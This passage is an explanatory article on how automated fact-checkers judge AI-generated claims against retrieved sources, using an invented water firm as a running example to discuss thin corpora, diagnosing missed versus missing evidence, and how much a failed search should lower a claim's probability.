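# Checking AI claims against sources when the sources are sparse or missing

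## How checking against retrieved sources works, and what it assumes

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement holds up against written evidence. The field developed around journalism, and much of it now deals with the output of large language models, which write fluent prose that mixes true and false statements. A typical system searches a collection of documents, called its reference corpus, for passages about the statement and then has a language model compare them with it. The corpus may be Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web. Judging whether the retrieved passages support or contradict a claim is called a grounding check. The method works best on subjects people have written a lot about. Many subjects have less written about them, so the corpus is thin, meaning that it holds few relevant documents, partial ones, or only unreliable ones.

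In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant about Ziwa Water, a two-month-old firm in a Kenyan town. The only documents about the firm are its own website and one press release. Both give a founding month and a staff number, and neither mentions regulators. The assistant makes three claims: the firm was founded in October 2026, it employs 40 people, and no regulator has fined it.

### The steps of a grounding check

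*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides fact-checking into claim extraction, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Most systems for checking long texts follow that order.

Extraction comes first because a sentence is too large to judge as a whole. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that the average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The checker therefore splits the text into short claims that each state one fact. It also replaces pronouns with names, because "it employs 40 people" can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to. Some systems also drop claims that evidence can't settle, such as opinions, advice and fiction.

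Next the checker needs a search query. The simplest choice is the claim itself. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) instead searches for the subject's name alone, so that the text being checked cannot influence which sources are found. Commercial assistants that search while answering write their own queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected real conversations from four of these assistants and found that nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The median number of queries per prompt was between two and four, depending on the platform.

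Retrieval then ranks passages by the words they share with the query, by how close their meaning is to the query's in a learned numerical representation, or by both. The judging model reads only the top-ranked passages, so even a system that searches the whole web may base its verdict on a few paragraphs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each search returns at most 40 candidates and the judging model receives at most eight passages. The pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) finds five Wikipedia pages for a claim and keeps the five best-matching chunks.

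The judge compares each claim with its passages and picks a label. The three usual labels come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Other annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". They used the last label for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute. A claim with this label is an unsettled claim. For example, Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to count Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer against the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships and the description does not rule that out.

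*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) moved the task to the open web, with 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them from web pages. The dataset also added a fourth label, for claims with conflicting evidence and claims that mislead by leaving out context.

Last, the checker adds up the verdicts. FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues built for biographies, is a plain fraction:

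score of a text = claims that the corpus supports ÷ all claims in the text

The corpus is Wikipedia and there are only two labels, supported and not supported. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), also splits text into single facts but, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, replaces the fixed corpus with live Google searches. VeriScore, introduced in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), also uses Google. It extracts only claims that evidence could in principle settle, and gives each one of three labels. A claim is supported when the evidence bears out every part of it, contradicted when the evidence conflicts with at least one part, and inconclusive when some part has no evidence either way, or evidence both ways. The final score also rewards a text for containing enough supported claims, so a model cannot score well by writing one safe sentence. None of these measures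 detects a claim that the text leaves out or words too vaguely to check, a gap that *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out. Scores can also change substantially depending on how a measure treats unsettled claims.

### Truth, support and attribution

Writers on the subject often confuse three questions: whether a claim is true, whether a given reference corpus supports it, and whether the page cited for it supports it. A grounding check answers the second. The third needs an attribution check, which tests whether the cited source exists and supports the claim.

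The standard test for attribution comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to the cited passage, [sentence]". For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a reader can subtract one from the other and affirm that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude whether the passage is correct and leave source quality to a separate measure.

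Suppose the assistant cites the press release to support the claim that Ziwa Water has a staff of 40. The claim passes the attribution check and a grounding check against the open web, but a check against Wikipedia leaves it unsettled because Wikipedia has no article on the firm. None of these checks can show whether 40 people work there, though the payroll would.

Checking a claim against a corpus and checking it against its cited source can give different results in ordinary cases too. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, examined articles on notable people and found that about 27% of the claims they annotated in the article bodies were not supported by the accessible sources cited there. A checker that uses Wikipedia as its corpus would pass all of those claims, but an attribution check on Wikipedia's own footnotes would fail them. An answer can also be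 correct when its citations do not support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes. Amani and colleagues found that this commonly happens when a claim in an assistant's answer matches a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models in three steps, testing whether the link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the stated facts. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant. The pages supported the stated facts for only 39% to 77% of citations, depending on the model. The remaining claims are not necessarily false, because the third step, "Fact Check", gives a zero if the page contradicts the claim, if the page does not mention it, or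 if the judge is unsure.

Label names like these confuse whether a claim is true with whether the sources support it, and they appear throughout the field. Lin and colleagues define their task as evaluating a claim as "supportive (i.e., true) or refuted (i.e., false)", and *Stick to What You Know* labels claims True, False or Not known based on a few retrieved passages. Min and colleagues are more careful and say explicitly that they score support by a given source, not a single global truth. Schlichtkrull and colleagues likewise warn that their labels "relate only to the evidence recovered".

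### The hidden assumption

People nevertheless use the second question to answer the first, which assumes that if a claim is true, the corpus records it and the search will find it. The first part of this assumption concerns corpus coverage, the share of the relevant facts that a reference corpus records, and the second concerns retrieval. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) identifies the assumption in RARR, an earlier tool that searches the web for evidence for a model's claims and revises any that lack it. RARR assumes that the evidence exists somewhere on the web.

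FActScore's labels rely on this premise, since a claim can be marked "not supported" just because the source doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims with that label in biographies written by the search engine Perplexity. For seven of them, no sentence in the source contradicted the claim. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which the annotators counted as an error because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. That reasoning may be fair for a film star's better-known roles, but it is much less convincing for his donations, which an encyclopedia could easily leave out.

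The test sets also make the problem hard to see. Min and colleagues sampled only people who have a Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues drew their claims from about 50,000 popular pages, so the corpus was bound to cover most of the subjects. Professional fact-checkers had chosen to check every claim in AVeriTeC, and only 6% to 9% of the claims, depending on the part of the dataset, were labelled "not enough evidence". A checker can do well on all three test sets without being tested on a firm like Ziwa Water.

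The share of unsettled claims grows when the material is less selected. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model answers against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for about 42%. Because there were so few contradictions, the researchers scored contradicted and inconclusive claims together as "unsupported". They concede that with such a system it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is an invention.

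Saeed and Razniewski had the model GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. In a random sample of 1,000 subjects, 567 had a Wikipedia page. Among those that did, the unsettled share of claims rose with distance from Bush, from 4% at one link (based on only ten articles) to 14% at two links and 43% at six. The refuted share stayed between about 1% and 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not produce more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation fails to reach the model's knowledge of them. The figures do not establish this, because a short page has few sentences that could contradict a claim, so the refuted share would stay low even if many of the unsettled claims were false.

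The assumption that retrieval will find evidence when it exists also fails. Schlichtkrull and colleagues searched Google for evidence on 20 AVeriTeC claims. Searches using the claim and machine-written questions found useful evidence for nine claims, while searches using the human annotators' questions found it for 16. So for at least seven claims, useful evidence was on the web but the automatic queries missed it.

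### Ways a corpus can be thin

Coverage can fail in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

- Nobody has written anything. Of the 433 subjects in Saeed and Razniewski's sample that had no Wikipedia page, 122 also had no usable evidence on a list of 133 vetted websites. Ziwa Water is in this position for any checker that searches only Wikipedia.
- Documents exist but leave out the point at issue. One of the claims that Song and colleagues examined was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned the era and the stuffed tigers together. Ziwa Water's website, in the same way, has nothing on fines.
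- The only documents come from interested parties, or are false. A firm has reasons to overstate its staff, and a press release usually repeats what the firm supplied, so Ziwa Water's two documents amount to one witness. Deliberate falsehood is a related danger, above all in a data void, a subject on which a search returns little that is reliable and whoever publishes fills the results.
- The documents are in another language. A notice in Swahili from the county government may never surface for an English query. Saeed and Razniewski saw a milder form of this when they had three models write on three historical topics. Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia proved the hardest to verify, with 35% of one model's claims unsettled, and they put this down to Wikipedia's weaker coverage of subjects outside the English-speaking world.
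- The documents are too new. Thorne and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from June 2017, and nothing later can count for or against a claim there. A live search engine has a shorter delay but still has one, and an official record of a firm set up in October may not be in its index by December. Verdicts of this kind expire: Saeed and Razniewski note that a claim they could not verify today may become verifiable, or refutable, later.

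In all five cases, the judge may receive the same thing, a few passages that are irrelevant to the claim. It can then abstain, which means declining to give a verdict and telling the user that the knowledge is lacking. Or it can use prior knowledge, which is what the model learned in training.

Dataset builders differ on whether annotators may use knowledge beyond the sources. Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to use world knowledge in their verdicts. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators use common sense when the evidence is incomplete. For example, if a source shows that 33% of a group had received a vaccine by 31 January, an annotator may reason that 50% by 1 February is unlikely. In deployed assistants, Amani and colleagues found that claims with no basis in the search results, which probably came from the model's memory, had poor factual accuracy.

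A model whose training ended before October 2026 has no information about Ziwa Water, but it may have a good deal about small water companies, such as how many people they tend to employ and how often regulators fine them. The checker has to decide whether this general information is enough to judge the claim about the 40 employees or the one about the clean record, or whether it should abstain on both.

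## Telling a missing source from one that was missed or misread

A checker may return "not enough information" on the claim that Ziwa Water employs 40 people for at least four reasons, and only the first is a gap in the sources. The corpus may lack the evidence, as Wikipedia does here. A checker that searches the web may miss the press release, perhaps because *ziwa* is the Swahili word for lake and the results are full of pages about lakes. The judging model may receive the press release but overlook the sentence with the number. Or the model may mark the claim as supported, and a later rule that requires two independent sources may change the verdict to "not enough information".

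Adding documents to the corpus helps only if the corpus lacks the evidence. If the press release is already there but the search misses it, the checker needs a better query or ranking. A stronger judging model wouldn't help, because it would never receive the text. If the model has the press release but overlooks the number, more searching is wasteful and may do harm. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in systems that answer questions from retrieved text, retrieving more passages made it more likely that the right one was among them, but answers were best at a moderate number of passages and then got worse. Someone also has to decide whether to keep the rule. Requiring two independent sources is reasonable when a firm describes itself, but the verdict then reflects a policy, and the user should know that.

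### Following the evidence from store to verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to fool checkers, and 100 from AVeriTeC. A 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 judged all 293. For 228 of the claims, the datasets list the evidence that annotators relied on, so the researchers could look for it in the document store, among the candidates that a search returned, and among the passages that the model read. They also saved the model's verdict before and after applying a set of validation rules.

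They ran the claims against two kinds of store. The small stores held only evidence that the annotators had used. FEVER's had 46 passages, so a search that returned 40 of them was unlikely to miss the relevant evidence. The full collections held 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

With the small stores, a single search per claim gave the judge the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims. This figure doesn't show how well search works in general, because the researchers deliberately made searching easy to expose the errors that come after it. Accuracy was still only 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC, where a checker that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%. The most common error after retrieval was a false "not enough information" verdict. The checker gave this verdict on 34 claims that the annotators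 had marked as supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and on the other 18 it gave a different verdict that the validation rules replaced.

One of the 18 was a FEVER claim that Labor Day "is incapable of honouring" what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule accepts that verdict only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. No passage met this condition, so the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". This case would count as a success for retrieval and a failure for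 accuracy, but neither measure would locate the fault. Taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have given the right answer here and in four similar cases.

The rules caused only ten of the 18 errors. The case-by-case list shows that the judge's verdict had been right in those ten. In the other eight, including the Labor Day claim, the rules replaced one wrong answer with another.

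Seven of those ten came from a single rule. When a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", the rule has the model check whether the passages establish who said what, and when. One AVeriTeC claim concerned the first coronavirus case that Milwaukee County "had declared" by a certain date, and another was that 35% of revenue "goes to states". The words "declared" and "states" triggered the rule even though neither claim reports anyone's words, and two correct refutations were blocked as a result. Over all 100 AVeriTeC claims, validation lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. On the two Wikipedia-based datasets, it made almost no difference.

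A program's decision rule can also prevent it from returning "not enough information" when that is the right answer. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a small model scored how far each retrieved sentence supported a claim, contradicted it or was neutral. The program then compared only the support and contradiction scores, so neutral scores could never decide the outcome. The program mislabelled 978 of the 1,025 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", including one that it labelled "support" even though 97% of the weight was on neutral.

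The 15 abstentions by Pavlíček and colleagues' judge seem to come more from a strict standard of proof than from careless reading. The judge did not accept that a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film refuted the claim that it is a horror film. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated source, and the judge replied that this did not settle whether the event had happened. Some of these abstentions are defensible, since a film can belong to two genres. The researchers had the AI model Claude propose these explanations and treat them as exploratory, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

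On the full collections, accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Searching repeatedly did not recover the loss. The table covers every wrong verdict on a claim with annotated evidence, whichever wrong label the checker gave.

| Where the annotated evidence dropped out | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---:|---:|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
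| The search found it, but it did not reach the judge | 2 | 3 |
| The run failed for a technical reason | 4 | 2 |
| It reached the judge in full | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

All 37 errors in the top row are AVeriTeC claims for which the collection lacked a page that the annotators had cited. The figures don't prove that the missing pages caused those errors. The checker correctly judged more than a third of the claims with a missing page, presumably because other pages helped or because it guessed well. Accuracy also fell by 33 points on claims whose cited pages were all in the collection, compared with 25 points on the others. The bottom row has a weakness too, because evidence from AVeriTeC's full collections counts as complete if the judge received any passage from each cited page, even one without the relevant fact.

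On the Wikipedia-based claims, by contrast, errors on claims with annotated evidence stayed at 27, and accuracy fell because of the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these right with the small stores and 14 with the whole of Wikipedia. For 39 of the 65, the small store had contained nothing on the subject, so the judge only had to recognise that the passages were off-topic. With the whole of Wikipedia, the checker retrieved pages on the subject, and the judge usually labelled the claim supported or refuted. The researchers did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified.

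These counts describe one small model in one system, and the researchers had used the same 293 claims while developing it. On 714 new Wikipedia-based claims, accuracy against the full collection was close to the earlier figures. To find out whether other models also abstain, the researchers gave ten judge models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same passages for each claim. Every judge abstained on some of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The number ranged from 17 to 82, and the 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest. Frequent abstention is therefore not unique to the original model, and using a larger model within this range does not reliably reduce it. But nobody checked whether the passages contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been correct. On 26 of the claims, at least seven of the ten judges abstained, which could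 mean that the passages were inadequate or that the models shared a stricter standard than the annotators. The test also doesn't show how the largest commercial models would behave.

### Whether models recognise that evidence is missing

A verdict of "unsettled" is informative only if the judge gives it when evidence is missing and not when it is present. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, were the first to test this by deliberately removing evidence. They took claims that three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all tiny by current standards) had all judged correctly, deleted a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence, and asked people whether the rest still settled the claim. One claim said that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. With the word "heavily" deleted, the source supports only that he revised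 it.

When Atanasova and colleagues deleted parts of the evidence, their three models detected the omission in 63% of cases where part of a date was missing, but in only 21% where an adverbial phrase was. In 1,000 cases all three models treated the shortened evidence as sufficient, and people judged it insufficient in 430. In another 1,000 all three reported that evidence was missing, and people agreed in 972. The three models therefore rarely raised a false alarm together. By contrast, Pavlíček and colleagues' checker answered "not enough information" on 30 AVeriTeC claims and was right on six. Part of the difference arises because Atanasova and colleagues kept only claims that the models could already judge from the full text, which excludes most of the cases where a model has the evidence and still abstains. Adding examples with deleted evidence to the training data improved detection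 of missing evidence by up to 17.8 points on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

How well a checker recognises insufficient evidence depends heavily on the kind of missing evidence in its training data. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained several versions of a checker on scientific claims and varied only the examples labelled "not enough information". One version, trained with a fixed placeholder wherever evidence was missing, recognised the placeholder perfectly but recognised none of 54 test cases in which the evidence was on topic and human reviewers had found it insufficient. A version trained on a mixture of blank, irrelevant and closely related evidence recognised about 92% of them. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 96% without any such training, partly because it overused the label, which can raise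 the score on a test made up only of insufficient cases. It applied the label to 45% of all test claims, when the correct share was about 35%.

Related evidence is misleading because it does establish something, just not the claim being checked. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a genuine flood video posted with the wrong city and year. The footage shows that there was a flood, but not where or when it happened. Similarly, an article about water firms in the same county would be relevant to the claim about Ziwa Water's staff but useless for checking it.

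Automated checkers do very badly at telling a missing source from one they missed or misread when they check real claims from the web. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition between seven systems, all of which used open models on a single graphics processor. A verdict earned credit only if it was correct and the system's evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. No system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or on claims with conflicting evidence. The average score was 0.03 for the first group and 0.02 for the second, compared with 0.28 for refuted claims.

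Those scores are low partly because only about 42 of the 1,000 test claims carried the "not enough evidence" label, so some teams never used it. The scoring rule also mixes retrieval with judgement, because a system that correctly abstains scores nothing if it found different inconclusive pages from the annotators. A smaller human evaluation avoids that problem by having people give their own verdicts on the evidence the systems retrieved. Where people found the evidence insufficient, the systems had agreed in 24% of cases and had declared the claim supported or refuted in 70%. The systems therefore did misjudge the evidence they retrieved, mostly by deciding too readily.

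Newer models have not obviously solved this. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition on claims that combine text and images. The winning system scored zero on "not enough evidence" claims, and systems built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.14 and 0.05. The test set had only about 21 such claims, so a score of 0.05 means one correct case.

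### Auditing an unsettled verdict

In everyday use there are no annotations to trace, so a person has to do some of the work. The audit below works backwards from the final verdict because the last stages are the quickest to check. It only works if the system saved its queries, the candidate list, the passages the judge read, and the judge's reply as it was before any rule changed it.

1. Run the judge again on the same passages. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their small-store run, 20 of 293 verdicts changed although the judge had received identical requests. If the verdict changes, the claim may be a borderline case, and a single run says little about the corpus.
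2. Compare the judge's verdict with the final one. If a rule changed it, read the judge's reasoning and its marks on the passages to see whether the rule removed a sound verdict or caught an inconsistent one.
3. Ask someone who has not seen the verdict to read the passages. If they settle the claim for that person, the judge has either misread them or applied a stricter standard. A misreading calls for a different model or prompt, and a difference in standards calls for written instructions on which inferences count. Saeed and Razniewski gave their judge such instructions, with three worked examples, because without them a model tended to treat a source's failure to mention something as a refutation.
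4. Look through the candidates that did not reach the judge. If the evidence is there, the fault lies in the ranking or in the limit on passages.
5. Search the corpus by hand, using the subject's name, specific questions and any other language in which a source might exist. On the same 20 AVeriTeC claims that Schlichtkrull and colleagues had searched for, Akhtar and colleagues found complete evidence for six by searching for the claim alone and for 19 with a much larger set of queries. Those queries drew on the annotators' own questions and answers, which a live checker would not have.
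6. Open any pages that the corpus lists without text. In Akhtar and colleagues' collection, an average claim had 1,019 web addresses, and only 593 of them had yielded usable text. Cao and colleagues report that login walls and crude extraction software caused many such blanks, and that one team gained 24% more text on the claims by using a real browser.
7. Search outside the corpus. If evidence turns up there, the corpus has a gap that new documents can fill. If nothing turns up, record the queries and the date, since a failed search doesn't prove that no source exists.

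Suppose the audit of the Ziwa Water claim reaches step 5 and finds the press release in the index. The search is then the most likely cause of the error, but a later step may also be at fault. To check, the auditor can add the press release to the judge's passages and rerun the rest of the system. If the verdict is still "not enough information", better retrieval alone would not have helped.

This kind of direct test is especially useful when a checker searches in several steps, because an early mistake changes everything after it. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted errors at known points in such systems and then tried to locate them. When they corrupted text in the second search, a language model acting as judge identified that search as the source of the error in 49% of 51 cases, and the best of the four methods did so in 59%.

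Teams with thousands of failures need to automate some of the sorting. *RECTIFY* (2026) and *RAGExplorer* (2026) describe tools that assign each failure to a stage, and both check retrieval before attributing a failure to how the model used the evidence. RAGExplorer treats retrieval as adequate once 70% of the evidence has been retrieved. That threshold is risky for fact-checking because the missing 30% may contain the number the claim is about. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses a simpler test of whether the search returned the fact-checking article that matches the claim. A model should abstain when the article is absent and give a verdict when it is present. The test works only where someone has already matched claims to articles, and it counts an answer as wrong even if another article would have justified it.

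Pavlíček and colleagues also suggest rerunning a fixed set of claims with known evidence after every update to the store. The set should include claims for which the store has related but insufficient documents. Otherwise, a team that corrects a judge for abstaining too often won't notice when the judge starts giving verdicts without enough evidence.

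## When silence in the sources counts against a claim

An audit may find that the queries were sensible and the judge read the passages correctly, but that the corpus has nothing on the claim. Someone then has to decide whether this silence is evidence against the claim. If a search for fines against Ziwa Water finds none, that may make it much less likely that the company was fined, or hardly less likely at all.

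### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers have two standard ways to treat missing information, which Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, set side by side. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the database is false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, and the right answer is "unknown". To make this exact, they compare a knowledge base K, which is a finite set of statements such as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics", with an imaginary ideal one, Kⁱ, which holds every true statement on the subject. The closed-world assumption is then a simple rule:

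if a statement is not in K, it is not in Kⁱ

The running example is a small knowledge base that lists only one citizenship for Curie, Polish. If a user asks whether she was an Australian citizen, a program will answer "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one. The "no" happens to be right, but the program would also answer "no" for France, which is wrong because the knowledge base omits Curie's French citizenship. The open-world assumption avoids that mistake, but a program that follows it can never answer "no".

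The closed-world assumption suits records in which a fact holds only if someone has entered it. Nobody becomes a student without signing up, so we can safely conclude that a person missing from a university's enrolment database is not a student there. The open-world assumption suits collections that people build from whatever they come across, such as Wikipedia. Fact-checking systems use both, often implicitly. FActScore's annotators in effect made the closed-world assumption when they counted the claim about Kang Ji-hwan's donations as an error, whereas LLMpedia's judge follows the open-world rule that a claim's absence from the sources never refutes it.

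Some compromises treat only parts of a knowledge base as closed. Under the partial completeness assumption, if a knowledge base lists at least one value for a property of a subject, it lists all of them. If it lists none, there may or may not be any. So if it lists one award for Curie, she won no others, but if it lists no pets, she may still have had some. Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption often holds, and that it works very well for properties with only one or a few values, such as a birthplace. It works badly for awards, and in their example the knowledge base lists two of Curie's 37.

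The assumption would also produce an odd result for Ziwa Water. As long as no document mentioned a fine, a checker could conclude nothing about fines, but once a newspaper reported one, the checker would have to conclude that there were no others.

It is safer to rely on a statement that the list is complete, or on a total to compare it with. Some Wikipedia lists and film credits carry a note that they are complete, and other sources give a total. Suppose a regulator's annual report mentions 12 fines and its website lists 12 for that year. The list is complete, so a firm that isn't on it received no fine from that regulator that year. If the website lists only nine, a firm's absence is weaker evidence that it wasn't fined.

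This reasoning works only for facts that someone could in principle list in full. Razniewski and colleagues give hobbies as a counterexample. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count, so no list of his hobbies could be complete. "Controversies" are also hard to count, so a checker should be much more careful with the claim that a firm has had none than with the claim that it has had no fines.

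### How far a failed search should lower a probability

Most sources are incomplete but useful, and how strongly their silence counts against a claim varies. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before anyone searches. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds support if the claim is true, and *f* the chance that it finds apparent support if the claim is false. *f* is rarely zero, because sources contain mistakes. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) recall that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, when he was still alive.

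If the claim is true, the search finds nothing with probability 1−*r*. The probability that the claim is true and the search finds nothing is therefore *p*(1−*r*). In the same way, the probability that the claim is false and the search finds nothing is (1−*p*)(1−*f*). After a failed search, one of these two things must have happened, so the probability that the claim is true is the first as a share of both:

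probability after silence = *p*(1−*r*) / [*p*(1−*r*) + (1−*p*)(1−*f*)]

Suppose the claim starts at 50% and *f*, the chance that the search finds apparent support for a false claim, is 2%. In a nearly complete corpus, where the search would find support for a true claim 95% of the time, silence lowers the probability to about 5%. In a thin corpus, where it would find support only 10% of the time, silence lowers the probability only to about 48%.

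The starting probability matters too, as the table shows for *f* = 2%.

| Chance of finding support for a true claim (*r*) | Claim starts at 5% | Claim starts at 50% | Claim starts at 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5% | 48% | 89% |
| 50% | 3% | 34% | 82% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 5% | 31% |

A claim can end up with a probability of 5% because it started at 50% and a thorough search found nothing, or because it started at 5% and a poor search added almost no evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a checker reports only the final probability or only the label "refuted".

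The formula also covers the closed-world assumption, which amounts to setting *r* to 100%. Silence then reduces the claim's probability to zero, unless the claim was already certain. If *r* equals *f*, silence doesn't change the probability.

For an automated checker, *r* depends on the search and the judge as well as on corpus coverage, so silence from an almost complete register is weak evidence if the checker often misses entries. Suppose a register records 95% of the relevant facts, the search finds the right entry 60% of the time, and the judge recognises it 90% of the time. Then *r* is only about 51%, and silence lowers the probability of a claim that started at 50% to about 33%.

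Repeating a search of the same thin corpus helps less than one might expect, because the searches are not independent. If no page in the corpus records the fact, every query will fail for the same reason. Ten independent searches, each with an *r* of 10%, would lower the claim's probability from 50% to about 30%, but ten queries to the same corpus would lower it less.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

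Whenever *r* is greater than *f*, 1−*r* is smaller than 1−*f*, so by the formula, silence must lower the probability of any claim that isn't already certain one way or the other. People often object to any inference from silence with the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used in 2002 about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The formula shows that the motto is false as a general rule. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) makes this argument and sets out the conditions it needs.

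Silence in the sources counts against a claim only if somebody searched them. If I never look outside my cabin, I will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear has visited, so seeing none is not evidence that no bear came. This is easy to overlook in an automated system, because a checker that sends a bad query still returns a result. If a search for the firm Ziwa Water returns only pages about lakes, the system has hardly looked for the firm.

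The reasoner must also take all the relevant background knowledge into account. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. A bear would normally leave visible tracks, but with this friend around, the snow will be clean whether or not a bear has passed. Similarly, if a firm pays to have unfavourable articles removed from the web, a search for its fines would find nothing even if it had been fined.

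Stephens admits that the argument doesn't establish how much the probability should fall, and that other evidence may outweigh the silence. The motto is also logically correct, since a failed search never proves a claim false. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) similarly regard textbook examples of the fallacy as weak inductive arguments, a much milder criticism than calling them invalid.

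The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose 2009 treatment of the subject Stephens cites, more charitably takes the motto to mean that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. One of his examples is an expedition that looks for a fossil intermediate between two species. Finding one would favour common ancestry over separate ancestry. Failing to find one must then favour separate ancestry, but perhaps only slightly, because an expedition may well miss such fossils even if the species do share an ancestor.

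Sober's approach uses only the probability of the silence under each hypothesis, so it suits a checker that has no good way to choose a starting probability. It does require an accurate description of what the search found. If an expedition finds no intermediate fossil but does find other fossils, those are also evidence and may support either hypothesis. Similarly, "no fine found" is a poor description of a search that returned a long newspaper investigation into Ziwa Water's dealings with regulators. If the article mentions no fine, that is considerably stronger evidence against a fine than an empty results page, because the reporter would probably have mentioned one.

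The value of *r* is often a guess, which makes the result a guess too. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a given dig will find a given fossil. I think this is a serious objection in the fossil case, but a checker's developers can often measure *r* instead.

People using the checker can run it on fines they already know about and count how often it finds support. That rate will probably be too high, since the fines people know about are the ones that are easy to find.

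Razniewski and colleagues describe how a method biologists use to count fish can also estimate a source's coverage. A biologist catches and marks seven fish, releases them, and makes a second catch the next day. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the seven were about 40% of the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 17. Similarly, if newspapers report seven fines and court records list ten, four of which are also in the newspapers, then the newspapers cover about 40% of all fines. This estimate is too high if large fines tend to appear in both places and small ones in neither. Related estimators for Wikidata, a collaborative knowledge base, approached the true total for five of the eight classes that researchers tested.

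Silence can also be useful when nobody can estimate *r*. Brewer, writing about geology, defends inferences from absent evidence on practical grounds, because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Similarly, a checker that finds no record of a fine could try to find out whether the regulator publishes its fines at all.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

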